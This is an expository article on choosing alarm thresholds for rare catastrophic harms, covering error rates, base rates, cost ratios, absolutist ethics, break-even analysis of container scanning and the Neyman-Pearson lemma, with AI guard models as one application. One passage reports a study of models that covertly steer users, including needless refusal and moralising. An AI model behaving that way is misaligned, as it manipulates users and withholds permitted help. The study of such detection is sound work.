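# Setting alarm thresholds for catastrophic harms when the number of true cases is unknown

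## Scores, thresholds, errors and prevalence

A screening system gives each case a score, and the alarm threshold is the score at which the system blocks the case, sounds an alarm or calls in a human. The system may be a radiation monitor that checks trucks at a port, a program that watches patients' vital signs, or a filter on the questions people put to an AI model. Someone has to choose the threshold beforehand. Setting it too high lets through cases the system exists to catch, and setting it too low stops many innocent ones.

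Setting a threshold is routine for most detectors. Their operators count the errors, decide how much each kind matters, and adjust. It becomes hard when a single missed case could be a catastrophe and such cases are so rare that nobody knows how many there are. Developers of the most capable AI models face this problem with biological weapons. They increasingly rely on safeguards against such misuse but have no agreed way to judge whether the safeguards work, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The report asks developers to publish, among other things, how often their safeguards stop benign prompts. Testers can measure that rate, but no test of a safeguard will reveal how many prompts come from people who really mean to build a weapon.

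### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

A true case involves the harm the detector is meant to catch. Every other case is a harmless case, including lookalikes such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud, which shares most of its words with a fraudulent message. The operating threshold is the score at or above which the system acts.

Errors arise because the scores of true and harmless cases overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, which tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In its drawing, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A threshold anywhere in the overlap produces both misses and false alarms. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of true cases that score below the threshold, and the false-alarm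 rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that score at or above it. The detection rate, which doctors call sensitivity and computer scientists call recall, is one minus the miss rate.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. In a mammography example from the same article, a radiologist who acts on any probability of cancer above 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% catches 95 cancers but falsely alarms 50 women. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Changing the threshold only moves a detector to another point on its curve, while a better detector has a higher curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen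 harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A risk score can separate harmful cases from harmless ones well and still be used with a poor threshold. *SITO*, a commissioned study (Tuzhykov, 2026), tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.000, but its recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful messages. The score contained enough information to catch them all, so the misses came from the rule that turned scores into actions.

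The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more probable that score is among true cases than among harmless ones. If the two distributions are drawn as curves, it is the height of the true-case curve at that score divided by the height of the harmless-case curve. Swets and colleagues point out that it also equals the slope of the ROC curve at the point where the threshold is set to that score.

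The running example throughout is a made-up detector. It follows the textbook model in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), in which the scores of harmless cases and true cases follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread. The mean score is 0 for harmless cases and 3 for true cases, and the standard deviation is 1 for both. One million cases arrive a day. The cost ratio, which is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm, is 100,000.

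The likelihood ratio at a score s is then e^(3s − 4.5), which is about 1/90 at a score of 0, exactly 1 at 1.5, and about 90 at 3. A threshold of 1.5 is 1.5 standard deviations from each mean, so both error rates are 6.7%. Raising it to 2 cuts the false-alarm rate to 2.3% and raises the miss rate to 15.9%; lowering it to 1 reverses these two rates. The area under the ROC curve is 0.98, close to the 0.975 that Tuzhykov measured for the commercial service on English text, so the imaginary detector is good but not unrealistically good. Its score distributions are less realistic. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect, and real scores need not follow a bell curve in the tails, where strict thresholds lie.

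### From error rates to precision

Both error rates describe how cases score, given what they really are. Someone answering an alarm needs to know the reverse, the chance that a case is true, given that it set off the alarm. This chance is the precision (doctors call it positive predictive value), the share of alarms that are true cases. Precision depends on the prevalence, which is the share of all cases that are true cases and is not part of either error rate.

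The formula comes from counting. Let π be the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N cases, Nπ are true, and (1 − m)Nπ of those set off the alarm. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and fN(1 − π) of those set it off too. Divide the true alarms by all the alarms, and N cancels:

precision = (1 − m)π / [(1 − m)π + f(1 − π)]

By Bayes' rule, an alarm's precision depends on how common true cases are. In the running example, if 1 case in 100,000 is true, ten true cases arrive each day, and a threshold of 1.5 catches 9.3 of them on average. It also stops 6.7% of the 999,990 harmless cases, which produces about 66,800 false alarms. Precision is therefore about 0.014%, or one true case in roughly 7,200 alarms. On a test set in which half the cases are true, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of 93%.

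Odds show where the difference comes from. The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds that any case is true, multiplied by the detection rate over the false-alarm rate. That last ratio is about 14 here (93.3% over 6.7%) and stays at 14 whatever the prevalence. On the test set it multiplies even odds. In use it multiplies odds of one to 99,999. With the threshold held at 1.5:

| Prevalence | True cases a day | Missed a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
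|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.07 | 66,800 | 0.0014% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.67 | 66,800 | 0.014% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 67 | 66,700 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 668 | 66,100 | 12% |
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 33,400 | 33,400 | 93% |

Statisticians call prevalence the base rate, and ignoring it is the base-rate fallacy. The mistake is easy to make with evaluations, because the people who build a test set choose its prevalence. *The Sky Has Its Limits in COVID-19 Testing* (Linn, Tzafrir and Gueron, 2020) describes a study of 100 patients and 100 healthy people, so its prevalence is 50% by design. A test that classifies 90% of each group correctly has a precision of 90% in that study. Among 1,000 air travellers of whom 10 are infected, the same test finds 9 of the infected but also flags 99 healthy people, so its precision is 8.3%.

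Precision drops in the same way for AI detectors. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, asked language models to judge whether other models' answers covertly steered the user. In one category, needless refusal and moralising, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the bad answers with a precision of 82% on a set where half the answers were bad. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, so at 5% prevalence the formula gives a precision of about 19%. Tuzhykov's commercial service reached 95.7% precision on a balanced set of social-engineering messages, but at 1% prevalence its precision could be as low as 8.3% if both error rates are at the pessimistic end of their margins. For romance scams, the service raised no false alarms on the English test, but the same pessimistic calculation gives a precision of only 20%. The test had 235 messages, too few to rule out a false-alarm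 rate of 3.2%.

Computer security researchers encountered this problem early. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that writes one million log records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. That is a prevalence of 2 in 100,000, close to the running example's. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have a precision of 58%. Precision would fall much further, to about 2%, if the detector caught every intrusion but had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm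 rates of about 1 in 100, with a rare exception at 1 in 1,000.

### When nearly every alarm is false and the threshold is still right

A precision of 0.014% does not by itself show that the threshold is wrong. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and failing to flee from a real lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100, so an animal that flees from noises right at that probability will be wrong 99 times in 100 and still be behaving sensibly.

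The same arithmetic works for the running example. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of one unit and a miss as a loss of 100,000. With no detector, ten missed cases a day add up to a loss of 1,000,000 units. With a threshold of 1.5, the false alarms add up to 66,800 units a day and the remaining 0.67 misses to another 66,800, for a total of about 133,600. The detector is therefore better than nothing, despite its false alarms. Whether another threshold would reduce the loss further is a separate calculation. If the true prevalence is 1 in ten million, however, the daily loss with no detector is only 10,000 units, which is less than the loss from the false alarms alone, so the same threshold is worse than having no detector. Whether the detector is worth using at this threshold thus depends on both the prevalence and the ratio of the two losses.

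Nesse's argument also assumes that the animal keeps running whenever the alarm goes off. People may start to ignore alarms, and ignoring an alarm for a true case has the same effect as missing the case, whatever its score. Axelsson expected that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, though he had no measurements to support this. Swets and colleagues report a real case in which the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered a shutdown of collision-warning devices on airliners because they distracted pilots and air traffic controllers so much.

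Staffing also limits how low the threshold can be. If each alarm took five minutes to check, 66,800 alarms a day would require about 700 people working eight-hour days. A team that could check only 100 false alarms a day would need a threshold of about 3.7 and would miss 76% of the true cases. A detector can have a large area under the whole ROC curve but perform poorly at the false-alarm rates a team can handle, so *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends comparing detectors only over the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is tractable.

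### What depends on prevalence, and three ways of not knowing it

The miss rate, false-alarm rate, ROC curve and likelihood ratio do not depend on prevalence. A laboratory can estimate them from a sample that mixes true and harmless cases in any proportion. Precision, the number of misses and the expected cost (the average combined cost of misses and false alarms) do depend on prevalence. The number of false alarms also does, but it barely changes when nearly all cases are harmless. In the running example, it is about 66,800 a day whether there is one true case in a million or ten, while the number of misses grows tenfold. An operator can therefore know the workload quite well and have no idea how much harm is going undetected.

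AI safety benchmarks often report only error rates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates exposure to harmful content by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Requests for sexual content and for violent or extremist material had similar refusal rates, but users ask for sexual content far more often, so the estimated exposure to it was ten times higher.

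The error rates are independent of prevalence only while the mix of messages within the harmful and harmless groups stays the same. Tuzhykov's service flagged 10 of 171 harmless messages that closely copied a harmful one and none of 99 ordinary messages, so its false-alarm rate depends on what share of the harmless traffic consists of such lookalikes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises doctors to treat a test's error rates as stable, but notes that they can change with prevalence in practice.

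"Unknown prevalence" can mean several things that call for different responses. Sometimes nobody has measured the prevalence. Axelsson, for example, found figures on real intrusions hard to get and called his own probabilities subjective. The remedy in this situation is to count the true cases, and until someone does, any prevalence in the formula is a guess.

Sometimes true cases are too rare to estimate their prevalence by counting them in a random sample. In the running example, reviewers who checked 1,000 random cases a day would expect to find one true case every 100 days. Bombs in luggage are far rarer. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a proposed explosives detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 5 million false alarms for each real bomb. Solving the formula for prevalence gives about one bomb in 95 million bags. No affordable random sample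 would contain one, and finding none would show only that the prevalence is below some ceiling.

Even a properly measured prevalence can become outdated. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* stresses that prevalence is a property of the population, not the test, using the example of prenatal screening for chromosomal abnormalities. These affect about 1 in 1,000 pregnancies at age 20 and 1 in 38 at age 42, which raises the precision of the same test from 2% to 34%. A clinic can ask a patient's age, but the operators of a system that screens for attacks may not know when the population behind its cases has changed. If they keep using the old prevalence, their calculations will give exact-looking but wrong answers.

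## Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a threshold of 1.5 cuts the running example's daily loss from 1,000,000 units to about 133,600. Another threshold might cut it further. We can check by comparing the average loss from acting on a single case with a known score with the average loss from letting it through.

Let p be the probability that a case with this score is true, and let R be the cost ratio. Acting costs one unit if the case is harmless, so the expected cost of acting is 1 − p. Letting the case through costs R units if it is true, so the expected cost of that is pR. Acting is at least as cheap when pR ≥ 1 − p, in other words when the odds that the case is true, p/(1 − p), are at least 1/R. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before anyone sees the score, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score. Substituting and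 rearranging gives the expected-cost rule:

act when the likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − π) / (π × R)

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the right-hand side is 0.99999. The likelihood ratio reaches that value at a score of 1.5, so 1.5 was already the best threshold, with a minimum loss of 133,600. This threshold corresponds to the point on the ROC curve where the slope equals the right-hand side. There is only one such point here because the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score. If the scores of true cases were more spread out than those of harmless ones, very low scores would be suspicious too, and the rule would flag both ends of the scale.

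The rule adds up costs case by case, so it treats two misses as exactly twice as bad as one, and the 60,000th false alarm of the day as no worse than the first. That assumption fails when the review team is overloaded, because extra false alarms then delay the review of true alarms or make them harder to find.

### The same rule as a cut-off on probability

Many detectors give an estimated probability instead of a raw score. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the cut-off for them. Each decision can turn out in four ways, and each outcome has a cost. Write F for the extra cost of acting on a harmless case compared with letting it through, and M for the extra cost of letting a true case through compared with acting on it. The best decision is to act when the probability is at least

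p* = F / (F + M)

If correct decisions cost nothing, the system should act when the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + R), where R is the cost of a missed case divided by the cost of a false alarm. With R at 100,000, the system should act even on a case that is 99.999% likely to be harmless.

Elkan's formula keeps all four costs because even correct decisions can have costs. Nesse's animal uses calories when it flees, even if the lion is real. Elkan's example is a bank that approves or refuses credit card purchases. The bank earns 2% on a legitimate purchase and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs it $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 purchase if it is above about 2%. The cut-off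 hardly changes for larger purchases, because the earnings the bank gives up by refusing grow along with the possible loss.

Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which Elkan points out amounts to flagging a case only when its probability of being true is above 50%. In the running example, with a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a case reaches that probability only at a score of about 5.3. A system with that threshold would classify nearly every case correctly but miss 99% of the true cases.

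A probability estimate also depends on the prevalence in the data that trained the detector. Elkan gives a correction. If p is the right probability at an old base rate b, the right probability at a new base rate b′ is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

Suppose developers train the running example's detector on a set in which half the cases are true. A case with a score of 3 then gets a probability of 98.9%. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the formula lowers this to 0.09%, which is still 90 times the cut-off of 0.001%, so the system should act. At a prevalence of 1 in 10 million, the same case with the same score gets 0.0009%, just under the cut-off, so the system should let it through.

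Elkan's proof assumes that only the base rate changes, so that true and harmless cases each look the way they did before. It also applies only to correct probabilities, but real detectors often give poor ones. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common kind, rank cases fairly well but tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan advises finding by experiment which of their estimates corresponds to the desired cut-off. This is hard when the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, because checking it takes at least several hundred thousand cases with known answers.

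### Only the product of prevalence and cost ratio matters

When true cases are rare, 1 − π is practically 1, and the right-hand side of the rule shrinks to 1/(πR). The product πR has a simple meaning: it is the expected loss, measured in false alarms, from letting one random case through unexamined. In the running example the best threshold is 1.5 − ln(πR)/3, so every tenfold increase in the product lowers it by about 0.77. With the cost ratio at 100,000:

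| Prevalence | Prevalence × cost ratio | Best threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 3.04 | 51% | 0.12% | 1,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 66,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | −0.04 | 0.12% | 51% | 514,000 |

The best policy misses about half of the true cases at the lowest prevalence and flags about half of the harmless ones at the highest. The detector and the costs are the same in every row, and an operator who does not know which prevalence is correct has no basis for choosing among the three thresholds.

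Not knowing the cost ratio makes the threshold as uncertain as not knowing the prevalence does. If the prevalence is fixed at 1 in 100,000, cost ratios of 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million produce the same three thresholds. People who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore set different thresholds because they disagree about how often anyone attempts one, and people who disagree about both can set the same threshold. An outsider also can't infer either belief from the threshold alone. In the running example, a threshold of 2 implies that the prevalence multiplied by the cost ratio is about 0.22, which fits a prevalence of 1 in 450,000 with a cost ratio of 100,000 or a prevalence of 1 in 4.5 million with a cost ratio of 1 million.

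How much this matters depends on how good the detector is. If the mean score of true cases were 6 instead of 3, the best threshold would vary only from 2.23 to 3.77 over the same range of prevalences. Any threshold in that range would keep both error rates at or below 1.3%, so the choice would matter little. The choice is difficult when the scores of true cases and other cases overlap a good deal.

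### When the cost of a miss has no limit

If no cost ratio is considered high enough for a catastrophe, the threshold keeps falling until the system flags every case. The detector then contributes nothing, because its scores no longer affect which cases are stopped. With the prevalence held at 1 in 100,000, the rule flags 51% of harmless cases at a cost ratio of 10 million, 94% at a billion, and 99.9% at 100 billion. The bank in Elkan's example avoids flagging everything only because its cost of a false alarm grows too.

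Treating the cost of a miss as infinite makes the problem worse. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) describes a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which have a 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million chance of causing a deadly reaction. The doctor should obviously use the third. But an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so all three drugs have the same expected cost, and a doctor who minimizes expected cost could choose any of them. In the running example, thresholds of 1.5 and −3 tie for the same reason, since both leave some chance of a miss. If some true cases could get around the system altogether, even flagging everything would leave some chance of a miss and tie with the other thresholds.

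One possible solution is to treat a catastrophe as outweighing any number of false alarms, but only when it is likely enough. A system would then have to stop every case whose probability of being true exceeded a fixed cut-off, however many false alarms resulted. Below the cut-off, it could weigh missed catastrophes against false alarms in the ordinary way. Moral philosophers have examined this idea closely because some moral theories depend on it.

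### Absolute prohibitions and probability cut-offs

Absolutist theories forbid certain acts, such as knowingly punishing an innocent person, however much good those acts would do. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways such a theory could treat an act that only might be of the forbidden kind. It could forbid the act at any probability above zero, but this would rule out nearly everything, since almost any act might break some forgotten promise. It could forbid the act only when the probability is 100%, but people are hardly ever certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. Or it could forbid the act when the probability is above some cut-off in between.

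Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued against the cut-off with a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can stop a skier only by shooting him dead. The marksman's moral theory requires him to kill people who are deliberately trying to kill others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others unknowingly. He cannot tell which kind either skier is. Suppose the cut-off is 10%, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being unaware of the danger.

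The first premise is that the cut-off determines which acts are allowed. Each skier has an 8% chance of being unaware, which is below the cut-off, so the marksman may shoot the one on the left and may shoot the one on the right. The second premise, which Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", is that if each of two acts is acceptable whether or not you do the other, it is acceptable to do both. So the marksman may shoot both skiers. But the chance that at least one of them is unaware is 15.4%, which is above the cut-off, so if the cut-off also applies to the combined act, he may not shoot both. The premises cannot all be true, and Jackson and Smith gave up the cut-off.

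An absolutist could try to save the theory by judging each shot separately rather than as a pair. The encyclopedia describes a variant in which this defense fails. The marksman has a single bullet that can hit both skiers, so there is only one act to judge. It carries a 15.4% risk, so the theory forbids it. It is hard to believe that using two bullets instead would make the killings permissible.

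Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, rejected adding up risks across different people. On their view, the prohibition depends on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to his own 8% risk of being wrongly killed, which is below the cut-off. Nobody bears the 15.4% risk, so nobody can object to it, and the marksman may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two.

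Huemer raised two objections to this. The first is that the contradiction returns whenever two acts put the same person at risk. The second is that a limit on the risk to each individual gives absurd rankings. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war, and save many more lives than he takes, by any of three tactics. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, which is certain to kill a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per person forbids shooting the brother but allows destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%.

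Huemer also considered a limit on the total risk from a whole series of acts. Over millions of trials, even a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the cut-off will almost certainly punish someone innocent, so such a limit would rule out any criminal justice system in a large society. If the limit applied to each person's total separately, a juror who had taken part in a doubtful conviction before would need stronger evidence than a new juror hearing the same case.

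A screening system makes a long series of such decisions. With a threshold of 1.5 and a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, every case the running example lets through has a probability below 1 in 100,000 of being true. Although this cut-off looks very cautious for each case, the chance that the system misses at least one true case is about a half on any day and about 99% over a week. A limit on the total risk across the stream would force the threshold down as traffic grew, even if no individual case became more suspicious.

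The reply from Aboodi and colleagues helps with false alarms but not with misses. False alarms mostly affect different people, each of whom can object only to the chance of being wrongly stopped. A catastrophic miss, such as failing to stop the release of a pathogen, would endanger the same population every time, so the risks from successive cases add up for the same individuals and Huemer's objection applies. Absolutists may answer that a miss is a failure to prevent harm, and that their prohibitions cover only what a person does. That is a fair answer for a moral theory, but it leaves them with no absolute rule about misses and therefore no threshold.

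Cut-offs can also seem arbitrary, since it is unclear why one should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives a cut-off from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach at least one level. Choosing a dominated option seems irrational on any view. Tarsney treats breaking an absolute duty as worse than any ordinary outcome, and fulfilling one as better than any. He shows that, in the simplest case, the morally safe option dominates the risky one exactly when the risky one has at least a 50% chance of breaking the duty. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but 50% is too high a cut-off for rare catastrophes. In the running example, a system that stopped only cases at least 50% likely to be true would miss 99% of the true cases.

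Other philosophers keep the prohibition when the harm is certain and relax it when the harm is only a risk. The encyclopedia describes theories that cap the total value of lesser goods. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, then no number of lives saved justifies a certain killing, though a large enough number justifies a risk of up to 10%. Applied to alarms, a cap would mean that the millionth person wrongly stopped counts for far less than the first. Smith objects to such theories because of this kind of unequal treatment. He prefers to disregard risks that are small enough, an idea he takes from Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk*, but he judges smallness by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by its probability. A detector supplies probabilities, so using his proposal would require judging separately which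 misses count as abnormal.

Huemer proposes giving up infinite weights. If certainly doing a forbidden thing counts against an act with some finite weight W, a probability p of doing it counts with weight p × W. W can be enormous, so this still allows strong protection of rights. This is the expected-cost rule, with W as the cost of a miss. Absolutists have not conceded the point, and Smith's paper shows that they still have technical options. But none of the alternatives gives a usable alarm threshold without a further choice that is as hard to justify as a cost ratio. A very high but finite cost ratio is the better starting point for setting an alarm, though the threshold still depends on the unknown prevalence.

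### Break-even prevalence

Break-even analysis runs the calculation backwards. Instead of estimating the prevalence and deriving the decision, the analyst works out how high the prevalence would have to be for the decision to pay, and then asks whether a prevalence that high is credible. For a case with a given score, the expected-cost rule gives a break-even prevalence of 1/(1 + R × likelihood ratio). For a whole system with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the alarms are worth having when

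π / (1 − π) ≥ f / [(1 − m) × R]

In the running example, with a threshold of 1.5, this comes to about 1 in 1.4 million, or five true cases a week. We can use that figure without knowing the prevalence, as long as we are confident that there are more than five true cases a week or confident that there are fewer.

Researchers have used this method to assess whether inspecting every shipping container is worth the cost. A US law requires every container shipped to the country from overseas to be scanned with imaging equipment and radiation detectors. RAND's *Revisiting 100% Inspection* (2012) describes the requirement as highly politicised and poorly understood, and says its advocates point to a looming catastrophe, such as a nuclear weapon hidden in a container. Before Congress passed the law, Martonosi, Ortiz and Willis (2005), in *Evaluating the Viability of 100 per cent Container Inspection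 at America's Ports*, calculated the minimum likelihood of an attack that would justify the extra cost of inspection. They concluded that scanning every container is cost-effective only if the likelihood of an attack or the damage from it is quite high. Even then, they added, the cost of land and labour could make it infeasible unless the technology improved significantly.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) later estimated, in *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, that scanning at 453 foreign ports would cost an average of $150 to $220 per container. To illustrate the calculation, assume that ten million containers arrive each year, that an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, and that scanning would always prevent it. Scanning would then cost $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion a year, and it would break even if, without it, there would be one attack every 450 to 670 years.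 If the damage were $100 billion, the break-even rate would be one attack every 45 to 67 years.

Scanning would not always prevent an attack. *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter by a National Academies committee that reviewed a proposed new type of radiation monitor for cargo, separates the probabilities of detecting the material, identifying it correctly and intercepting it from the probability that anyone tries to smuggle it in. If each of those three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. If an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage, scanning then breaks even at one attempt every 230 to 340 years. Smugglers could also switch to rail or small boats, which would raise the break-even rate further. Attacks that scanning deters altogether count among its benefits, so the relevant rate of attempts is the one that would occur without the programme.

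The costs are also in dispute. INFORMS, in *Study on Keeping Nuclear Bombs Away from U.S. Shows Misplaced Fear*, reports a simulation study that compared two ways of inspecting containers. The existing method cost roughly $100 per inspected container and could handle no more than 5% of the US-bound traffic at one port, and 1.5% at a larger one, before queues grew out of control. The method the researchers favoured cost $1 to $2 for each container that passed. If nearly all of them passed, keeping the average near $2, the break-even rate in the illustration would fall to one attack in 50,000 years. A sceptic who found one attack in 500 years too pessimistic might accept one in 50,000, so the verdict on scanning could depend more on the choice of equipment than on beliefs about how likely an attack is. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the customs agency had neither worked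 out the programme's total cost nor analysed the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

The committee on radiation monitors accepted that nobody can specify the likelihood of a nuclear attack precisely, but still thought a structured comparison of costs and benefits could guide the decision. Such a comparison is useful when the break-even rate is far from any plausible attack rate. If a measure pays for itself only when there are three attacks a year, the absence of attacks is good evidence against it. The method is weakest where the possible loss is largest. In the illustration, the break-even rate is one weapon in about 5 billion containers, and no one has an informed opinion on whether the true rate is 1 in 5 billion or 1 in 500 billion. Restating the rate as attacks per century makes it easier to discuss but adds no evidence. An advocate can always make a measure look worthwhile by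 claiming a greater loss, which lowers the break-even rate.

Passing the test does not mean that the threshold is right, either. In the running example, a prevalence of 1 in a million is above the break-even point for a threshold of 1.5, and the system loses about 73,500 units a day, compared with 100,000 with no detector. Raising the threshold to 2.27 would cut the loss to about 34,900. Each threshold has its own break-even prevalence, and comparing a system only with no detector favours its existing threshold.

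The answer is also inconclusive whenever the break-even point falls inside the range of prevalences that people find credible. In the running example, the break-even point is 1 in 1.4 million. If all anyone can say is that the prevalence is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, the alarms could be either worthwhile or wasteful.

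## Setting the threshold by a cap on missed cases

The expected-cost rule requires the prevalence and the cost ratio, but an operator screening for rare catastrophes may know neither. Developers of guard models, the filters that flag harmful prompts and answers in AI systems, often face this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several guard models at the standard cut-off of 50% probability because the ratio of harmful to harmless cases, which is needed to tune the threshold, "is often unknown".

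A cap on the miss rate lets the operator choose a threshold without either number. The operator decides, for example, that the system may miss at most 1% of true cases, then chooses the threshold that meets this cap with the fewest false alarms. In the running example, 1% of true cases score below 0.67, so the operator sets the threshold there. About 25% of harmless cases score above it, which produces 250,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 2,600 people.

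This calculation does not use the prevalence. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates why this matters with two bell curves. When one class becomes twice as common as the other, the threshold that minimises total errors moves from 1 to 0.65, and the rate of the more serious error rises from 16% to 26%. The threshold that caps this error rate at 5% stays at 1.65.

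### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

A rule that caps one error rate and minimises the other is called a Neyman-Pearson rule, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They proved the Neyman-Pearson lemma in 1933, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Applied to a cap on misses, the lemma covers the rule that acts whenever the likelihood ratio is at or above a cut-off c, with c chosen so that the miss rate equals the cap. No other rule that meets the cap has a lower false-alarm rate.

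The proof compares this rule, A, with any rival, B, that misses no more true cases. Cases that both rules flag count equally for each, so only the cases that one rule flags and the other doesn't can make a difference. Among these cases, B must catch at least as large a share of all true cases as A does. But every case that only A flags has a likelihood ratio of at least c, while every case that only B flags has a lower one. B therefore flags more harmless cases for each true case it catches among them, so its overall false-alarm rate cannot be lower than A's.

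Suppose someone changes the running example's rule to ignore some scores near 2 and flag some near 0 instead, while catching the same number of true cases. At a score of 2, the likelihood ratio is about 4.5, so catching 0.1% of true cases there produces about 220 false alarms a day. At a score of 0, the ratio is 1/90, so catching the same 0.1% produces about 90,000.

In *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the lemma in economic terms. Flagging a few more scores catches extra true cases but also raises extra false alarms. It makes sense to keep adding scores until the extra true cases no longer justify the extra false alarms. The ratio of the two at any score is the likelihood ratio, so the cut-off acts as a price for trading one against the other. At the running example's threshold of 0.67, the likelihood ratio is 0.084, so catching another 0.1% of true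 cases means stopping about another 1.2% of the harmless ones.

The lemma assumes that the operator knows both score distributions. It also applies to a threshold on the likelihood ratio, and a real detector's score may not always rise with that ratio. A threshold on such a score can still meet the cap, but it will produce more false alarms than necessary.

Coarse scores cause a different problem. Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, gives an example with three possible readings, where the rule must keep false alarms at or below 5%. The only non-random rule that ever acts and meets this cap catches 0.2% of true cases. Acting on a random third of the most suspicious readings also meets the cap and catches 33%. Dudley notes that people very rarely use randomised rules, and an operator who ignored two thirds of the most suspicious cases at random would struggle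 to defend that choice after a disaster.

True cases can also be of several kinds. Neyman and Pearson found that the best rule against one alternative is often not the best against another, and that the relative probabilities of the alternatives may then matter. A cap on the overall miss rate can hide poor detection of one kind, because a system that misses 1% of true cases might be missing every case of a rare kind. The operator can set a separate cap for each kind, but each cap then needs its own evidence. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) treats the problem of setting separate caps in a general form.

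### Which error the rule caps

Detection theory usually applies the lemma in the opposite direction. In *Significance, Power, and the Will to Believe* (2009), Shalizi describes the standard procedure as fixing a tolerable false-alarm rate and then minimising misses. Radar engineers often work this way. In the running example, capping false alarms at 1% gives a threshold of 2.33, which misses 25% of true cases.

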